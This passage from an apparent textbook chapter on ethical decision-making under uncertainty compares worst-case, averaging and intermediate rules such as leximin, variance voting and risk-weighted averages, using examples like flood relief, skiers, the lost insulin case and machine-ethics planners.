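The method also makes it meaningful to call the square-root officer cautious. If she places the late boat a third of the way up the scale when she compares differences, but at 0.58 when she considers gambles, the gap measures how much she dislikes risk. An officer who places it at a third both times is neutral toward risk.

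All this depends on whether the officer's judgments about differences have a definite meaning. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) imagines someone who claims that saving Edward's life is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte's. Until she explained the number, we would take her to mean only that saving Edward is considerably better, as we would if she had said 4 or 5.8. She could explain that saving ten people with lives like Edward's is as good as saving thirty-seven with lives like Charlotte's. The officer could likewise express her steps in numbers of patients cured of a particular illness, but only if curing the fortieth patient adds as much value as curing the first. If she explained her steps by the gambles she would accept, she would be using the first method again. So the difference method is the more neutral of the two, but it requires judgments that many people can make only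 roughly, though a rough judgment is enough at least for the truck and the boat.

### Incomparable outcomes

Both methods assume that the officer can compare any two outcomes. Suppose the flood also threatens the village's archive. She may find that saving the archive is neither better nor worse than sparing forty patients a week of fever. The two may not be equally good either. If they were, sparing forty-one patients would be better than saving the archive, because it is better than sparing forty. But she may find that saving the archive is neither better nor worse than sparing forty-one.

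No single number can represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) explains that the completeness part of the order axiom is there to exclude such cases. If the officer tries the gamble method anyway, she might find that saving the archive is better than the gamble when p is below 0.3, worse when p is above 0.45, and impossible to compare with it in between. The difference method also fails, because she cannot rank a step that ends at the archive against some of the steps that end at patients.

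Puristic evaluation has the same problem. A plan might end either with the archive saved and the patients feverish, or with the archive lost and the patients free of fever. If she can't compare those outcomes, the plan has no worst outcome to determine its value.

MacAskill and colleagues note that Erik Carlson has shown how interval or ratio measurement can coexist with incomparability. One simple way to combine them is to assign the archive a range of values, from 0.3 to 0.45, and to rank two plans only when every value in that range gives the same order. A plan certain to save the archive then ranks below the truck, whose average is 0.5, but has no definite ranking against the boat, whose average is about 0.42.

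### Lives and headaches

Some people think that one kind of harm is worse than any amount of another. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the view that taking an innocent person's life is always worse than giving any number of people mild headaches. Philosophers say that preserving life has "lexical" priority in this view, because headaches matter only when the options are equal with respect to preserving life, just as the second letters of two words affect their alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same.

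This view conflicts with continuity if it also applies to risks. If any risk of a death, however small, is worse than one headache, then no gamble between no headache and a death is exactly as good as one headache. The view also conflicts with the Archimedean condition. If each additional headache makes things worse by the same amount, headaches can be added endlessly without the total ever becoming as bad as a death.

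One could try to keep a single scale by giving a death infinite disvalue, but expected value would then not distinguish a small risk of death from a large one. Smith illustrates this with a doctor choosing between three medicines for a disease that is otherwise fatal. All three cure it, but they have a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. The third is obviously best, but infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three have the same expected value and the doctor may choose any of them.

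Another option is to make each additional headache count for less. Smith considers values of −1 for one headache, −1½ for two, −1¾ for three and so on, and −2 for a death, so that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But Smith objects that this places different value on different people's well-being, and averaging makes the problem worse. Seven headaches have a value of about −1.984, while a 99 per cent chance of a death has an average value of −1.98. Someone who averaged these values would therefore accept a 99 per cent chance of killing someone to spare seven people a headache.

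A better solution gives up the single scale. Each outcome gets a pair of numbers, with a death as (−1, 0) and a headache as (0, −1). We compare two outcomes by their first numbers, and use the second numbers only if the first are equal. The doctor's three medicines have average first numbers of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the third ranks highest. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the general result, which Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. A person who satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity still ranks gambles by expected value, but each value may be a list of numbers, compared in the same way. So she can average outcomes without putting them all on one interval scale.

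Hausner's result does not cover the purist, because she also violates independence. Lexical priority is a view about how bad outcomes are, while she refuses a gamble even between outcomes that are close together. She would also rank the doctor's three medicines equally, since each might kill the patient. She can still use pairs of numbers, because they put outcomes in order.

The pairs make everyday risks hard to justify. In Smith's example, driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, so the first number for the drive is −0.00000001. That is worse than the 0 for staying at home, no matter how many friends have headaches. Smith would let people ignore risks below a threshold, which he calls de minimis risks, and compare plans using the possibilities that remain. A threshold based on probability raises the problem of the twenty girders again,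 because someone can divide one risk into many smaller ones. To avoid this, Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, rather than improbable. Someone who holds the headache view must therefore either refuse ordinary drives or find a principled way to decide which risks to ignore.

### Two standards with unrelated units

So far each outcome has had one ethical value, or one ordered list. An agency might instead score whole plans by two standards, such as how much suffering they relieve and how fairly they treat the hamlets around the village. It could do this even if it knew what would happen under each plan. Suppose plan X scores 4 for relief and 1 for fairness, and plan Y scores 2 for each. X has the higher average, and Y has the better worst score. But if the agency had used fairness points a third as large, every fairness score would be three times as high, so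 Y would have the higher average and X the better worst score.

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Average, X | Average, Y | Worst, X | Worst, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fairness tripled | 4 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 added to fairness | 4 and 11 | 2 and 12 | 7.5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 becomes 3 on both standards | 4 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

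The proofs that averages and minimums keep their order hold only if the same change is applied to all the numbers. Tripling only the fairness scores violates that condition, so a separate interval scale for each standard is not enough for either rule.

Tripling the scores can also mean either that the differences in value are larger than believed or that the unit is smaller. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) makes this point about measures of different people's well-being. If someone doubles every number, the new numbers might describe lives that are twice as good, or the same lives in units half as large, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. In the agency's case, the tripled scores might reflect a discovery that differences in fairness matter three times as much as staff had thought. That would be a good reason to prefer Y on average. If only the size of a point has changed,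 the plans are no different, and their ranking should stay the same.

To rule out arbitrary reversals, the agency must be able to compare the standards with each other. MacAskill and colleagues define two relevant kinds of comparison between rival moral theories, and they allow a theory to stand for a single moral consideration. Standards are *unit-comparable* if we can say how a difference on one compares with a difference on the other, for instance that X's advantage in relief matters twice as much as Y's advantage in fairness. They are *level-comparable* if we can say whether a plan does better on one standard than the same plan, or another plan, does on the other.

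Averaging requires comparable units. Once the units are fixed, the agency may still add 10 to every fairness score, as in the third row, because this raises both averages by 5. It can't do this when judging by the worst score, because X's worst score becomes its relief score and X overtakes Y. Judging by the worst score requires comparable levels, since the agency has to know whether X's fairness is worse than its relief. If the levels are comparable but the units are not, the agency may apply the same increasing change to both standards, as in the last row, which preserves the order of the worst scores but not of the averages. Here puristic evaluation requires information that averaging does not, and it loses the advantage it had when there was a single ranking of outcomes.

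It is often unclear where a common unit could come from. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. On both views, saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but this doesn't fix a single exchange rate between the two theories, because the rate depends on whose life is used to set it. Suppose a drug gives people nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. For someone who has lived 16 years, the gain is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. If saving this person counts equally in both theories, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian ones. For someone who has lived 64 years, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the rate is roughly 16.5 to one. Riedener reports that several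 philosophers doubt such comparisons altogether, including Edward Gracely, who calls them "essentially meaningless".

### Choosing a rule by the information available

MacAskill and colleagues respond that the right rule depends on what the agent can compare. They liken this to a view about ordinary uncertainty, on which an agent should maximise expected value if she has definite probabilities and use maximin if she has no idea of them. They are writing about an agent who has some credence in each of several moral theories. If the theories have interval scales and comparable units, she should maximise the credence-weighted average.

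If the ethical theories only rank the options and nothing can be compared across theories, one recommendation is the Borda Rule. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. The agent weights these scores by her credence in each theory and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose she has a credence of 35 per cent in a theory that ranks A above B above C, 34 per cent in one that ranks B above C above A, and 31 per cent in one that ranks C above B above A. If she followed the theory she finds most credible, she would choose A, which is last in the other two rankings. Under the Borda Rule she would choose B, which is first in one ranking and second in the other two.

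Some theories fall between these situations because they have interval scales but no common unit. The Borda Rule would ignore the interval information in these theories, as an example from the book shows. In the example, the agent gives each theory a credence of one half. The last two columns show the results of the Borda Rule and of the method that MacAskill and colleagues prefer.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average of raw scores | Borda score | Average after rescaling |
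|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Option B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Option C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −0.30 |

C has the highest raw average, but only because the second theory happens to use larger numbers. The Borda Rule gives a three-way tie, although B is nearly the best option under both theories. The preferred method, *variance voting*, selects B. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance (the average squared distance from their mean) and then takes the credence-weighted average.

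The aim is to give equal influence to theories in which the agent has equal credence. A simpler method, from the philosopher Ted Lockhart, gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that rate almost every option at one of the two extremes. They imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible case is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1 per cent in an absolute ban on lying. If the two theories' best and worst values are matched across all possible choices, a single lie is as bad under the second theory as the agony of 10 billion people is under the first. Sophie would then have to tell a murderer the truth about where her family is. Equal variance avoids this, because a theory that divides options between two extremes has a large variance for its range and is therefore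 given a narrower range.

Another argument is geometrical. A theory that scores every option equally has no influence on the choice, so a natural measure of a theory's influence is the distance between its scores and the nearest set of equal scores. That distance corresponds to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

The agency could use variance voting for X and Y if it had no rate of exchange between relief and fairness and wanted to weight them equally. The size of a fairness point would then no longer matter. But the two standards favour different plans, so with only X and Y to compare, the plans tie after rescaling. Adding a plan Z that scores 3 for relief and 0 for fairness breaks the tie in favour of X, although nothing about X or Y has changed. The method also does not help an agency that judges by the worst score, because that requires a common level and variance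 voting supplies only a common unit.

Variance also depends on how the agent counts the options, just as equal-weight averages depend on how the officer counts the ways a bridge can fail. In one of the book's examples, two theories have the same variance, 54, over four options. If the agent splits one option into two morally equivalent versions, the variances rise to 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that two versions of an option share the size of the original. The agent must then decide how large each option is, which is easy when one option is plainly a copy of another and much harder otherwise. She must also decide whether to equalise the variance over every conceivable option or only over those available to her. MacAskill and colleagues favour the available options, partly because nobody can survey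 all the others, but say they are not confident about this.

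## Evaluating a sequence step by step

An evaluator can judge a multi-stage plan by considering all its possible endings together, or by working backwards from the last stage to the first. Puristic evaluation and the probability-weighted average give the same value either way, but the equal-weight average often doesn't.

### Working backwards

Suppose a relief team sets out for a second village. If the river is low, the team wades across and achieves all its goals, an outcome worth 10. If the river is high, the team must take the hill road, where mud, fog or fallen rock will delay it. Any of these delays leads to an outcome worth 2, so the plan has two branches and four possible endings.

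The worst ending is worth 10 on the low-river branch and 2 on the hill branch. The lower of these, 2, is also the lowest of all four endings. The two methods always agree, because the worst ending of the whole plan must also be the worst ending on its own branch.

Now suppose the river is as likely to be low as high, and the three delays are equally likely. The hill branch averages 2, so the plan averages (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Averaging over all the endings at once gives the same result, since the ending worth 10 has a probability of 1/2 and each of the three endings worth 2 has a probability of 1/6, for a total of 5 + 1 = 6. The two methods agree because the probability of an ending is the probability of reaching its branch multiplied by its probability within that branch, and working backwards only changes the order of the multiplications.

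Equal weights don't have this property. The average of the four endings is (10 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 4, while the average of the two branch averages is 6. If the agency could instead send mules, with a certain result of 5, it would choose the mules by the first method and the team by the second. The methods disagree because the first gives low water a probability of 1/4 and the second gives it 1/2. Sinn's proposal to divide the possibilities in stages would favour the second method.

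Researchers in automated planning have relied on working backwards since the mathematician Richard Bellman developed the method in the 1950s. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ethical decisions. When a moral theory measures utility, the paper gives each stage the probability-weighted average of what may follow. When a theory condemns any chance of breaking the law, the paper counts a stage as a violation if anything that may follow is a violation. If a violation scores 0 and no violation scores 1, the second procedure is puristic evaluation with only two values.

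Someone who works backwards includes later gains in the value of an earlier action, and so can accept a temporary loss that leads to a larger gain. Lindner and colleagues point out that a utilitarian who judged every action in isolation, by its immediate effect, could never accept such a loss, even if the later gain were much larger and depended on it.

### What length does

Suppose every step of a plan carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, given that the earlier steps went well. A disaster ends the plan with an outcome worth 0, and finishing safely is worth 10. The average outcome of an n-step plan is therefore 10 × 0.99ⁿ.

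| Number of steps | Chance of finishing safely | Average value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.04 | 0 |
| 68 | 50.5% | 5.05 | 0 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 3.66 | 0 |

If the alternative is a guaranteed 5, someone who judges by the average will accept a plan of up to 68 steps and reject anything longer. Someone who judges by the worst outcome will reject even a single step, and would do so even if the guaranteed alternative were only 0.1. Adding steps doesn't change the puristic value, just as adding weak bridges didn't.

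The equal-weight average again depends on how the outcomes are listed. For 100 steps, it is about 0.1 if a disaster at each step counts as a separate outcome, and 5 if all the disasters count as one outcome.

Length lowers the probability-weighted average only if each step adds a new risk. Suppose instead that the only danger is a 1 per cent chance that the axle is faulty and will break on the first step. The average is then 9.9 whether the sequence has one step or a hundred.

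A person may also continue a plan partway through that she would have refused at the start, even though her standard hasn't changed. A 100-step plan is worse on average than a certain 5. But after 32 steps she knows that 32 possible disasters didn't happen, and continuing through the remaining 68 steps is slightly better on average than a certain 5, if that is still on offer.

### Choices still to come

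Many plans leave some decisions for later. Suppose that if the bridge fails, the truck's medicine is lost (worth 0), whatever the officer has planned for the other side. If the bridge holds, her team can either treat only the nearest streets (worth 3) or treat the whole village and leave a nurse behind (worth 7). Before the truck leaves, the two versions of the plan have the possible outcomes {0, 3} and {0, 7}, so both have the puristic value 0. Once the truck is across, 0 is no longer possible, and the officer prefers 7 to 3.

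If two plans differ on only one branch and she strictly prefers one of them beforehand, she will still prefer it when she reaches that branch, because a plan with a worse minimum there can't have a better minimum overall. So her preferences don't reverse outright, but she may have no preference beforehand, and so no reason to prepare for the better ending. She can partly avoid this by working backwards and settling the last choice first. She then plans to aim for 7, although this doesn't raise the value of the plan above 0.

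Working backwards doesn't help if the officer has to accept a possible loss in advance to keep the later choice available. Suppose the nurse needs a bag of equipment, and losing the bag with the medicine would lower the worst outcome from 0 to −0.1. With the bag, the outcomes are {−0.1, 7}, and without it they are {0, 3}. Puristic evaluation now favours leaving the bag behind, so if the bridge holds, the officer will be limited to 3 and wish she had brought it. If she judged by the average, she would take the bag unless the bridge's chance of holding was below about 2.4 per cent.

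Averages still reflect such differences, as they did with the dosage leaflet. If the chances are even, the step from 3 to 7 raises the average by 2, as calculated before the truck leaves. It would still raise the average slightly if the bridge were nearly certain to fail.

### Two skiers

The risk of each step in a plan may seem acceptable even when the risk of the whole plan does not. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) uses this to argue against absolutism, the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the benefits. An absolutist who refuses to run any risk of such an act can do almost nothing, which is the charge of paralysis again. The usual remedy is a threshold that permits an act if its chance of breaking the prohibition is small enough.

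Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* retells an example in which two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Your moral theory requires you to shoot a skier who means to kill but absolutely forbids shooting one who doesn't know what he is doing. You can't tell which kind of skier either one is. Suppose each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and your threshold for an acceptable risk of killing an innocent person is 5 per cent. Each shot is below the threshold, but if you fire both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent. It seems that you ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, but ought not to shoot both.

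Neither puristic nor liberal evaluation has this problem on its own. Under a rule that forbids any possible violation, two acts that each carry no risk of violation also carry none together. Averaging also avoids the problem if the value of the pair is the sum of the values of the two acts. Suppose saving ten people is worth 10 and killing an innocent person is worth −100. Each shot is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 on average, and the pair is worth 12. The conflict comes from comparing probabilities with a cutoff, as it did with the bridge's twenty girders.

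One reply is that nobody should add these risks together. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that moral constraints protect individual persons, not sums of persons. Each skier can object to a 4 per cent chance that you are killing him unjustly, but no one faces the combined risk of 7.8 per cent. This reply works well for the skiers but less well when all the steps endanger the same person, since a hundred 1 per cent risks to one patient are a large risk to that patient.

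Tarsney reaches a similar result with a different argument. On the view he calls Minimalism, a risk threshold applies only to single choices, and a series of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. If you could kill both skiers with one bullet, Tarsney says you are still making two choices, because you control separately whether each skier dies. But if your only options are to shoot both or neither, you have a single choice with a risk of 7.8 per cent, and it is forbidden. Whether you may fire that bullet then depends on whether you could also have fired at each skier separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive.

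He accepts this drawback because he thinks every absolutist must accept a similar one. He starts with an agent who runs a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible once, it seems permissible a thousand times over a lifetime, with different people at risk each time, although at least one innocent death is then about 99.996 per cent likely. It also seems not to matter whether she takes all thousand risks at the same moment, or by pressing a single button. If the risks are then linked so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, the expected number of deaths is still ten, so this seems no worse. But the agent is now killing ten people for certain to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids.

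If each death has a fixed value, linking the risks does not change the average outcome. Under puristic evaluation, the linked version is better, because its worst outcome is ten innocent deaths rather than the thousand possible with a thousand independent risks.

An absolutist could instead apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything she does. If the threshold is 5 per cent, she could take five risks of 1 per cent in her life, which together come to 4.9 per cent, but not a sixth. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may not do what another may just because she has used up more of her "moral risk budget". For a single plan, though, a shared limit seems reasonable. An officer who splits one dangerous delivery into ten stages shouldn't get a separate allowance for each stage.

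The right threshold is also unclear. Tarsney derives one from dominance. Suppose you have a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. From best to worst, the possible outcomes are keeping a promise, going to the game when you made no promise, painting when you made no promise, and breaking a promise. If the probability that you promised is at least one half, helping gives you at least as good a chance as going to the game of reaching any given level of value, so you ought to help. Tarsney recognises that one half is far too high a threshold for graver matters and leaves room for stricter rules. A judge, for example, shouldn't punish someone who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent.

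Other philosophers give up probability thresholds. Seth Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* replaces them with a broader decision-theoretic approach to killing under uncertainty. Tarsney objects that giving violations finite values and averaging them removes most of what made the original view distinctive. If killing an innocent person counts as −100 and each life saved counts as 1, saving 101 people would justify an act certain to kill an innocent person.

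In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) tries to keep both the prohibition and the averages. He gives each outcome a "duty value" that measures how badly it violates the agent's duties, and excludes any act whose average duty value is too low. The agent then picks the remaining act with the highest average value overall. If a killing has a duty value of −10 million and the limit is −1,000, no benefit can justify a risk of killing above one in 10,000. An agent can still get around the limit by splitting one act into several, though not by splitting one bad outcome into several, which leaves the average unchanged. Two acts with average duty values of −600 would each pass, but together they come to −1,200, so the limit has to apply to the whole plan.

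### Plans in computer systems

In their work on machines that plan ethically, Lindner and colleagues avoid the choice between the worst outcome and the average by giving every plan exactly one final state. Events outside the planner's control can happen, but only at fixed times and with known effects. The value of a final state is the sum of the values of the facts in it. In their version of the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A survivor counts 1 and a death −1, so diverting the tram scores 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian test permits only plans that reach the best available state, so it requires diverting the tram.

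Under the "do no harm" test, a plan is impermissible if leaving out some of its actions would have prevented at least one harm in the final state. Diverting the tram fails because the one person would have lived if nobody had pulled the lever, while doing nothing passes. The test must cover every combination of actions because two actions may each be enough to cause the same harm, so leaving out only one of them would not prevent it.

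Lindner and colleagues' deontological test permits a plan only if none of its actions is bad in itself. The verdict therefore depends on the plan's worst action rather than its worst possible outcome, much as in the old theological maxim about defects. Lindner and colleagues also describe an earlier system, by Louise Dennis and others, that orders plans by their worst violations of ethical principles.

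Grandi and colleagues come closer to puristic evaluation. Each action in their model has a definite effect, so an agent is uncertain only about what other agents will do. They rank histories by the number of values satisfied at each level of priority, starting with the most important. In their pessimistic comparison, they rank each plan by its worst history, without using probabilities.

Pessimistic comparison cannot separate the childcare robot's plans in the toy-sharing example. Whatever the robot plans to do, Adam could block all its moves while Beth moves the toys so as to violate as many values as possible, so every plan has an equally bad worst history. Grandi and colleagues prove that pessimistic comparison can never separate plans in a domain where any plan by one agent is compatible with the worst history of all. Optimistic comparison, which looks at the best history, does separate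 plans in which the robot takes someone's toy from plans in which it doesn't. But it fails when several agents could each empty a bin, because a lazy agent's best history is one in which somebody else does it.

One proposal is to consider blame as well. An agent may be blameworthy for violating a value if its own plan made the violation unavoidable, or if it could have prevented the violation given what the others did. A robot that never takes a toy can't be blamed when Beth takes one from Adam on her own, even though the worst history is as bad as before. Blame therefore distinguishes plans by what the robot contributes to the worst case, but it ignores probability, because a violation counts against the robot if any behaviour by the children, however unlikely, would make the robot blameworthy.

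### Defending a plan afterwards

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. You imagine each way your choice might turn out and ask, from that point in the future, whether the decision was defensible given what you knew when you made it. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns this procedure into a program that looks for an option acceptable on every branch. If there is none, it looks for the option acceptable on the most probable branches.

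Hypothetical retrospection can recommend a different option from puristic evaluation, although in both, one unacceptable branch is enough to reject an option. In Hansson's example, you can have an apple, or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. Puristic evaluation recommends the apple, because tossing the coin may leave you with nothing. Hypothetical retrospection recommends the coin, because even if you lost, you could defend having taken an even chance of something much better than an apple, whereas you couldn't defend having passed up that chance for the apple.

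With a single numerical theory, the program's rule is the same as liberal evaluation. An outcome of one option counts against an outcome of another only if it is better and its option had the higher average beforehand. Nothing can count against the option with the highest average. Any option with a lower average must have at least one outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best option, so it is never fully acceptable. In the flooded village, both outcomes of sending the boat can be objected to because the truck might have treated everyone and was better on average. No such objection applies if the truck is sent and the medicine is lost, so the program would send the truck.

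The procedure can differ from averaging when several moral theories apply. In their 2025 extension, Kolker and colleagues compare whole policies, which specify an action for every situation that may arise at each stage. To calculate a policy's "non-acceptability", the program multiplies the number of objections to each possible history by that history's probability, then adds the results. It chooses a policy with the lowest score. Splitting one history of a rival policy into two similar ones can add objections and raise the score, so the choice can still depend on how outcomes are listed. The program also evaluates histories only from their end, whereas Hansson would have the agent look back from points along the way as well.

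### The lost insulin

Kolker and colleagues test their planner on a case from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. A new supply will arrive in two hours.

In the simple version, Hal has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each hour without insulin, so his chance of surviving both hours is 0.4², or 16 per cent. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. Each death has a value of −10.

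| Plan | No deaths | One death | Two deaths | Average value | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | 60% | 30% | 10% | −5 | −20 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | 24% | 72% | 4% | −8 | −20 |
| Wait two hours | 16% | 84% | 0% | −8.4 | −10 |

Liberal evaluation favours stealing at once, while puristic evaluation favours waiting, because stealing might kill two people and waiting can kill only one. Hal will probably die if the choice is to wait. Puristic evaluation also favours waiting under the absolute rule against theft, because stealing would certainly violate that rule. Calculating the average for waiting in stages gives the same result as before. The second hour is worth −6, so the first is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4.

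The experiments use a longer version with twenty ten-minute steps. Someone may catch Hal on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for what he takes. The planner treats Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories. If the theories rank equally, it chooses stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Kolker and colleagues think the score is above zero because Hal may take the insulin and die anyway, in which case he has endangered Carla for nothing. If Hal's life has priority, he steals and the score is 0. If Carla's life has priority, he waits and the score is again 0, because no benefit to Hal can then justify any added risk to her. The same lexical priority made it hard to justify a drive to the pharmacy.

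Adding an absolute rule against stealing, ranked equally with the two lives, raises the score to 0.237 but doesn't change the decision. In another run, a rule allows stealing with compensation, and Hal leaves the larger sum. The score is 0.147, but that run also ranks Carla's life below Hal's, so the lower score isn't evidence that compensation alone made the theft easier to defend.

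## Rules between the worst outcome and the average

Someone who finds the worst outcome too strict a test and the average too lenient can choose among several rules in between. The officer's original plans show how these rules differ. The truck leads to 0 or 6 and the boat to 2 or 3, with even chances in each case.

### Leximin and quantiles

Leximin is the closest of these rules to judging by the worst outcome alone. It compares the next-worst outcomes only when the worst ones tie. An officer who follows it sends the boat, because a worst outcome of 2 is better than one of 0.

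Ties between worst outcomes are common in practice. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) applies leximin to search engines and credits the rule to Amartya Sen. Most search systems fail completely on some query, so their worst scores are all zero. In one 2021 contest, 83 per cent of the entries tied when Diaz ranked them by their worst query. Leximin separates such entries, and its ranking can differ greatly from the ranking by average. One system fell from 6th by average to 36th under leximin, and another rose from 25th to 11th.

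Leximin needs only an order, because a strictly increasing change to the values leaves every one of its comparisons as it was.

Quantile rules also need only a ranking of outcomes. Dietrich and List define them by a parameter p between 0 and 1. The rule orders the n values from lowest to highest and picks the one in position pn, rounded up. A p of 0 picks the lowest value, a p of 1 the highest, and a p of one half the median if n is odd. With twenty equally likely outcomes and a p of 0.1, the officer would judge a plan by its second-worst outcome, and she could promise the village at least a nine-in-ten chance of doing that well or better. The truck and the boat have only two outcomes each, so any p up to one half compares their worse outcomes and favours the boat, while any higher p compares their better outcomes and favours the truck.

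The median is hard to apply here because two outcomes have no single middle value. Dietrich and List suggest either taking the lower of the two middle values, which favours the boat, or accepting every value between them as a median, which gives ranges of 0 to 6 and 2 to 3 and no ranking. The usual method, averaging the two middle values, would make the median the same as the average here, and it needs an interval scale.

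Dietrich and List like the median partly because extreme values can't distort it. They cite the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report on about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. If a few of the high guesses had been a million pounds, the median would have been the same. This is an advantage when the numbers are estimates, since an absurd estimate is probably a mistake, but a terrible outcome is something that could actually happen. The plan with nine outcomes worth 10 and one worth −50 has a median of 10, and the median would still be 10 if the terrible outcome were worth −5 million. Quantile rules also violate dominance, because improving an outcome makes no difference unless it changes the value at the chosen position.

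### Giving weights to ranks

In the early 1950s the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for people who have no probabilities. They choose a weight w between 0 and 1, multiply the best outcome by w and the worst by 1 − w, and add the results. The truck is worth 6w, and the boat is worth 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w, so the truck ranks first if w is above 0.4. With w at 0 the rule is the same as puristic evaluation, and with w at 1 only the best outcome matters. The rule ignores all outcomes between the best and the worst, so plans with the outcomes {0, 1, 6} and {0, 5, 6} always tie.

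A similar rule combines the worst outcome with the average. If m is the weight on the worst outcome, the truck is worth 3(1 − m) and the boat is worth 2m + 2.5(1 − m), or 2.5 − 0.5m. The truck ranks first if m is below 0.2. Unless m is 1, this rule respects dominance, so the officer hands over the dosage leaflet. It still has a smaller version of the jump that Harsanyi objected to. If m is 0.1, the truck is worth 6 when its bridge is certain to hold, but about 5.4 when the bridge has one chance in a billion of failing.

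Expected shortfall, which banks use to measure the risk of large losses, is the average over a plan's worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of the total probability. If the officer looks at the worst half, the truck is worth 0 and the boat is worth 2. If she looks at the worst three quarters, she counts the half in which the truck loses the medicine and a further quarter in which the medicine arrives. The truck is then worth (½ × 0 + ¼ × 6) ÷ ¾ = 2, and the boat, by the same method, is worth 2.33. The two plans tie when the share is five sixths, and the truck ranks first when the share is larger.

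Search researchers use a similar measure, as Diaz explains. They take the quarter of queries on which a system scores worst, average the scores for the worst one, the worst two and so on, and then average those averages. With eight queries, the worst score gets a weight of three quarters and the second-worst a weight of one quarter. Measures like this and expected shortfall include more of the bad outcomes than the minimum does, but they leave out improvements outside the chosen share, so an officer who looks only at the worst half still has no reason to hand over the leaflet.

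The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted average avoids both the jump and the blind spot. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, which the plan is sure to reach or exceed. It adds the increase in value from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) is just p, the result is the ordinary average. A cautious person might use p² instead, which lowers every probability between 0 and 1. The truck is then worth 0 + ¼ × 6 = 1.5 and the boat is worth 2 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25, so she sends the boat. As the bridge becomes safer, p² rises smoothly to 1 and the truck's value to 6. Buchak applies her rule to utilities, but it works the same way for ethical values.

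All the rules in this group are rank-weighted averages. They sort the outcomes from worst to best and give each place a weight, which may depend on the probabilities, so that the weights add up to 1. The minimum puts all the weight on the lowest place. Changing every value from v to av + b, with a positive, keeps each outcome in the same place, so the proof that this change preserves the ordinary average's ranking works for all these rules. They therefore need only an interval scale, but an ordinal scale is usually not enough. For example, with two outcomes and w at 0.5, Hurwicz's rule is the average, whose ranking changed when the officer recoded the 6 as a 4.

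### A floor, then the average

Another compromise rejects any plan whose worst outcome is below some floor, then picks the plan with the highest average among the rest. If the officer sets the floor at the boat arriving the next morning, the rule rejects the truck and she sends the boat. If she sets it at losing the medicine, both plans pass and she sends the truck, which has the higher average. If she sets it above the boat's late arrival, neither plan passes and she needs another instruction. Checking the floor requires only a ranking of the outcomes, but comparing the averages requires an interval scale.

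The philosopher Richard Hare argued for something like this, and *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) quotes his argument at length. People insure their houses because losing a house without the money to replace it would be a calamity. They want to rule out the calamity, which is different from making the worst case as good as possible. Once everyone has an acceptable standard of living, a large gain for people who are better off may justify a small loss for the worst off, but maximin does not allow that trade.

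A strict floor brings back the problem of remote accidents. Any chance of a drowning puts a plan below the floor, so the officer would again need a cutoff for negligible possibilities.

### Averages of transformed values

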